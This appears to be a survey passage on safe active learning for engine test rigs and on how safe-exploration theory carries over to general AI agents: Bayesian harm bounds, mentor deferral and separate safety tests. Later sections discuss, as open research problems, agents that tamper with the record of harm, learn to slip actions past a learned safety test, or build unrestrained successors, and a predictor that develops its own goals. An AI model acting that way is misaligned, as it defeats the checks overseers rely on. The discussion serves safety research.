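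Schillinger's thesis also compares safe active learning with an older method, which works through a fixed list of settings and skips those that a classifier predicts to be unsafe. The older method tried three unsafe settings and skipped three others. Its final error was 4.8 percent of the mean pressure, compared with 6.1 percent for safe active learning. On this system, safe active learning reduced the number of violations but did not produce a better model than well-spread measurements. With only two inputs, an even spread already covers the range well, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems with many inputs.

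### When a whole movement has to be safe

The pressure in the rail also depends on what the engine did a moment ago. A model of this behaviour needs recent inputs as well as current ones, and the experimenter has to keep the inputs moving to collect the data. Zimmer and colleagues therefore choose a short movement $\tau$ in each round, such as a ramp from the present inputs to a new end point. The movement passes through $m$ measured points, and all of them have to be safe together:

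$$\xi(\tau) = \Pr\big(g(x_1) \ge 0,\ \dots,\ g(x_m) \ge 0\big) > 1 - \alpha.$$

If each of five points is safe with 99 percent probability, the whole ramp is safe with a probability between 95 and 99 percent, depending on how strongly the points are correlated. This probability has no exact formula, so the algorithm estimates it by drawing many possible safety curves from the GP and counting how many stay at or above 0.

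Strict levels need many draws. Confirming a probability of 99.9 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 draws with no failures. Tebbe and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024), reduce this number by estimating the median of the curve's most extreme value and deriving a proven limit on the rare cases from it. Estimating the median takes far fewer draws than estimating rare extremes directly.

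Among the safe movements, Zimmer and colleagues choose the one with the largest determinant of the predicted covariance matrix, which measures joint uncertainty over all the movement's points. They prove that the average determinant shrinks towards zero as the trials accumulate. But the determinant can be small while each prediction is still uncertain. For example, two points with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.99 have a determinant of about 0.02. The theorem also doesn't show that the algorithm eventually covers the whole reachable safe region, as SafeOpt's does.

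In a simulated test, the method reduced the model's error and covered the safe region faster than choosing safe ramps at random. Zimmer and colleagues also ran it on a physical high-pressure injection system with 250 ramps of five points each. Under the theorem, limiting the risk over the whole run to 5 percent would require each ramp to be safe with 99.98 percent probability. The main comparison instead allowed each ramp a risk of at least 50 percent. This was acceptable because the system interrupted any ramp that exceeded the pressure limit, but the test did not use the theorem's guarantee.

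Schillinger ran a related algorithm on a car for five minutes, also with a required probability of only 50 percent. The pressure exceeded its limit of 18 megapascals once, reaching 18.1. The model predicted about as well as models trained on standard test signals, but all of them had large errors because they used too few past inputs. The car spent 64 percent of the time waiting for the algorithm to plan the next ramp.

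### Faster choices and several outputs

Amortized methods do the slow calculations before the experiment. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) trains a neural network on many simulated functions drawn from GPs, with an objective that rewards informative and safe choices. During the experiment, the network proposes the next input in a single pass, without updating a GP or solving an optimization problem. The paper reports that this is orders of magnitude faster and that the learned models are about as good.

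Without a GP during the run, however, nothing calculates the probability that a proposed input is safe, so the limit $N\alpha$ no longer applies. Safety then depends on how closely the real system resembles the simulated functions. A user could add a GP to check each proposal before the machine runs it. This would be slower but might still be much faster than a full search, since Schillinger's planner evaluated the safety of more than 200 candidate ramps on average for each one it ran.

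Many machines have several outputs worth modelling, such as an engine's exhaust temperature and emissions. *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2022) extends the approach to models that predict several outputs together. As with related tasks, data on one output inform the predictions for correlated ones, so an experimenter can measure a slow or expensive output less often. A wrong correlation is again dangerous if one of the outputs determines safety.

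### What the model offers a later optimizer

Schillinger compared safe optimization with safe active learning by using each to tune two gains of the fuel-pressure controller on the car, with 50 trials per method. Both used the same kind of safety constraint, and each tried two or three unsafe settings, all close to the limit. The safe optimizer concentrated its trials around the best gains and had the better controller at most stages of the run. Safe active learning spread its trials out and identified more of the safe region.

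The wider spread is useful if the goal changes. An engineer who first wants fast pressure control may later care more about smooth pump action. The best gains then move, possibly to a region where the optimizer made few measurements, and Schillinger expects that the optimizer would have to repeat its trials. The data from safe active learning probably still cover the new optimum. Searching the model also puts no strain on the machine, so the engineer can run a thorough global search, repeat it with other methods and try several definitions of good performance.

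A later safe search on the same machine also starts with safe settings already tested across much of the range, not just a single seed, and with a kernel fitted to data from the whole region instead of a small neighbourhood.

The engineer still has to confirm the result on the machine, because a search for the highest predicted value favours settings whose values the model overestimates. A model with a typical error of 6 percent also cannot reliably rank two settings whose values differ by 2 percent. The engineer can decide between the most promising settings by running a short safe optimization around them.

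## What does this work teach about safe exploration by general learning agents?

The methods described so far tune or model machines that have only a few adjustable numbers. A general learning agent, such as a household robot or a program that operates a computer, chooses long sequences of actions in situations that nobody listed beforehand. Safe Bayesian optimization offers such agents a useful design, where a separate test determines what the agent may try. But most of its guarantees don't carry over, because they depend on assumptions that can hold for a motor controller but usually don't for an agent in an open environment.

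### What AI safety researchers asked for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, lists safe exploration as one of its five problems. A learning agent has to take some actions whose consequences it doesn't understand, and these may destroy it or leave it in a state it can't recover from. Engineers often program the agent to avoid specific disasters. For example, a rule can make a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all. An agent running a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to list, so the agenda calls for a more principled approach.

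The agenda cites the work of Berkenkamp and colleagues as one candidate because it keeps safety and performance in separate functions. SafeOpt and its successors meet part of the request because they infer which settings would break a limit, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones. But a person still has to choose which quantity to limit, and the agenda focuses mainly on failures that designers had not foreseen.

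### How the assumptions fare

An agent often has a safe behaviour to start from, but whereas SafeOpt's seed can be a single setting, this behaviour has to cover every situation the agent meets, much as the contextual version of SafeOpt needs a certified setting in every context. Stopping may be dangerous, for instance for a car on a motorway, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes finding safe actions while waiting for a human's answer as a challenge. The usual substitute for a seed is a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in the agent's place.

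These algorithms assume that users can define harm in advance and measure it after every trial, and this is the assumption that fails most clearly for general agents. Even the quadrotor crashed when its only safety limit was on tracking error, because nobody had set a limit on oscillation. Harm can also be hard to measure. A motor controller reports how far it is from its limit, so the algorithm can detect a shrinking margin before anything breaks. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that people normally observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. An agent that escaped disaster by luck therefore gets the same feedback as one that was never in danger.

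A safety threshold is easy to set, but it may apply to the wrong unit. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phones, lets the user cap the expected share of actions that are harmful. It scores the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a cut-off. It chooses the cut-off using past actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. With a 1 percent cap and 1,000 labelled actions, the cut-off may let through at most 9 harmful ones, because $(9+1)/1001$ is just under 1 percent. The guarantee holds on average and requires new actions to be statistically like the labelled ones, but exploration tends to produce new kinds of action.

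The rate of harm can also be low per action but high per task, as *G-CARB* (2026) proves. Suppose every task takes 100 actions and half of all tasks end with a harmful one. The harm rate per action is then at most 1 percent in every task.

Similarity between actions can be approximated at best. Two nearby gains usually make a motor behave in nearly the same way, but two computer commands may differ by one character and have completely different effects. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a counterpart of the Lipschitz condition, which they call local generalization. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$. Then

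$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

With $L = 1$, copying what the mentor did in a situation 0.01 away adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. The algorithm doesn't need $L$ as an input. The distance can use any numerical description of the situation, but at least one description has to satisfy the condition.

The assumption of few parameters fails for general learning agents. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible action sequences, while methods with SafeOpt's strict form of safety have tuned at most a few dozen parameters.

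SafeOpt also assumes that a trial leaves the machine as it was, but an agent's actions change what it can do next. Turchetta and colleagues handle this in a version of GoOSE for robots that move from place to place. A place counts as safe only if the robot can reach it and return through other safe places. A rover should therefore not enter a crater it can't climb out of, even if the crater floor is harmless.

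*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this to movements with random outcomes, such as skidding on sand, and demonstrates the method on a real robot arm handling unknown objects. The method still assumes that the robot knows the probability of each outcome, the safety threshold and its own exact state, and that it starts in a region where it can always stay safe. In many other tasks, requiring a way back would rule out too many actions. An agent can't take back an email that someone has read, so under this rule it could never send one.

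Finally, harm has to appear before the trial ends, or the algorithm will record a harmful action as safe. An unstable pole falls within seconds, but a fault that an agent introduces into software may stay hidden for months. *agent-risk* (2026) studies episodes whose records end before anyone knows whether harm followed. If 10 percent of episodes are unresolved and the estimated harm rate among them may be wrong by 20 percentage points, the overall rate may be wrong by 2 points. As this error approaches the gap between the agent's true harm rate and the permitted rate, the testing needed to certify the agent grows without limit.

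### Bounding harm with many theories of the world

Some researchers have kept SafeOpt's principle of taking an action only if it is safe by a cautious estimate, but replaced the assumptions that fail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the GP with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Each also has a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The method uses the most pessimistic prediction among the plausible theories, because an average could hide a danger that only the true theory predicts. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

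| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Plausible if $\alpha = 0.2$ | Plausible if $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 2% | yes | yes |
| C | 0.1 | 40% | no | yes |

The average chance of harm in this example is 4.7 percent. The bound is 40 percent with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 2 percent with $\alpha = 0.2$, so the second bound is less cautious than the average.

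Let $P^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound for any action. The proof shows that, with this probability, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta P^*$. Any theory with a posterior probability above $\alpha$ is plausible, because the combined probability it is compared with cannot exceed 1. The true theory is therefore always among those that determine the bound.

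This theorem allows the agent's own actions to influence the data, and it needs no measure of distance between actions. But the user has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $P^*$, much as SafeOpt's users have to guess a norm bound. If $\delta = 0.05$ and the true theory has a prior of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005, and a single far-fetched theory can then block an action. If the list doesn't contain the true theory, the theorem doesn't apply. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) proposes an alternative for such cases. The agent considers a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst case, though someone still has to choose a set wide enough to include what actually happens.

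Bengio and colleagues tested their bound in a simulated game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so for $\delta = 0.05$ the theorem required $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the test rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With moderate values of $\alpha$, it performed about as well as the plain average. Even when the test used the true probabilities, allowing a 10 percent risk per action led to many explosions. If every action carried that full risk, 93 percent of 25-action runs would end in an explosion.

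The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until the recording fails, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well. A small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories under consideration. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the test can then block the first attempt to tamper.

### Agents that defer to a mentor

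In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that works without a definition of harm. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, then picks the plan whose worst-case reward across them is highest. It hands the decision to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

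Take any event $E$ that has not happened yet, such as a fire in the building. The agent's list contains the true model and a copy of it in which every reward is zero once $E$ has happened. Before $E$ happens, no data can distinguish the two, so the copy's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the copy, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The theorem states that

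$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model. If the mentor never causes $E$ either, it will probably never happen. With $c_E$ and $w$ both at one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 99.999999 percent.

Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less, though the paper gives no rate for either. The list of models must contain the true model and a copy for each event of concern. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally tractable only when the models are very simple.

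Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a similar result with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from anything new, and it yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It is never the first to cause $E$ if

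$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$, and $C$ is a constant.

They also prove a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor, but the bound grows with $L^2$. With $L = 1{,}000$, which covers only events with $K(E) + C$ below 10, the bound is vacuous until the agent has taken more than $10^{20}$ steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that no computer can run the exact agent, that it avoids harmless novelty along with harmful novelty, and that it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint.

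### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm uses a learning rule to propose an action. It asks the mentor for help if the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor is known to choose that action. Otherwise it acts alone, apart from occasional random requests. This approach avoids computing probabilities over models of the world.

They first prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with local generalization and a perfect mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections whose correct actions are unrelated, so the algorithm never asks for help in most of them.

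The algorithm succeeds if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. Its total risk of catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the excess risk over $T$ steps shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This method too works best when $n$ is small, since halving the excess risk takes 32 times as many steps if $n = 2$ and about 2 million times as many if $n = 10$.

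*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward and are never reset. In its example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions can't tell beforehand which is which. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, although the bound still worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

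These results assume a mentor who answers every request and rarely makes a serious mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent may explore too often or too fast for people to judge its actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) traces two accidents with self-driving cars mainly to people who did not engage with the safety features, rather than to faults in the features.

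### Can the safety test be separate from the agent?

Separating the safety test from the agent lets developers improve each independently. GoOSE and LoSBO already separate the two, and the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues can filter any agent's actions.

The objection to this approach is that these properties depend on the test being right about every action the agent might propose. SafeOpt's assumptions ensure that the test is right with high probability. A learned estimate of harm will be wrong about some actions, and an agent that earns more reward when its proposals pass may learn to find those actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

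Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the related danger that the predictor used as the safety test might develop goals of its own. They propose a training process that is never influenced by the effects of the predictor's answers. A dangerous predictor would then have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, though nothing in training would reward this. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are.

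The theorem measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would predict from the data, and it excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An agent searching for gaps in the test could exploit those mistakes. The separation is therefore a design worth keeping, but the safety of the whole system still depends on evidence that the test works on the actions this particular agent will propose.
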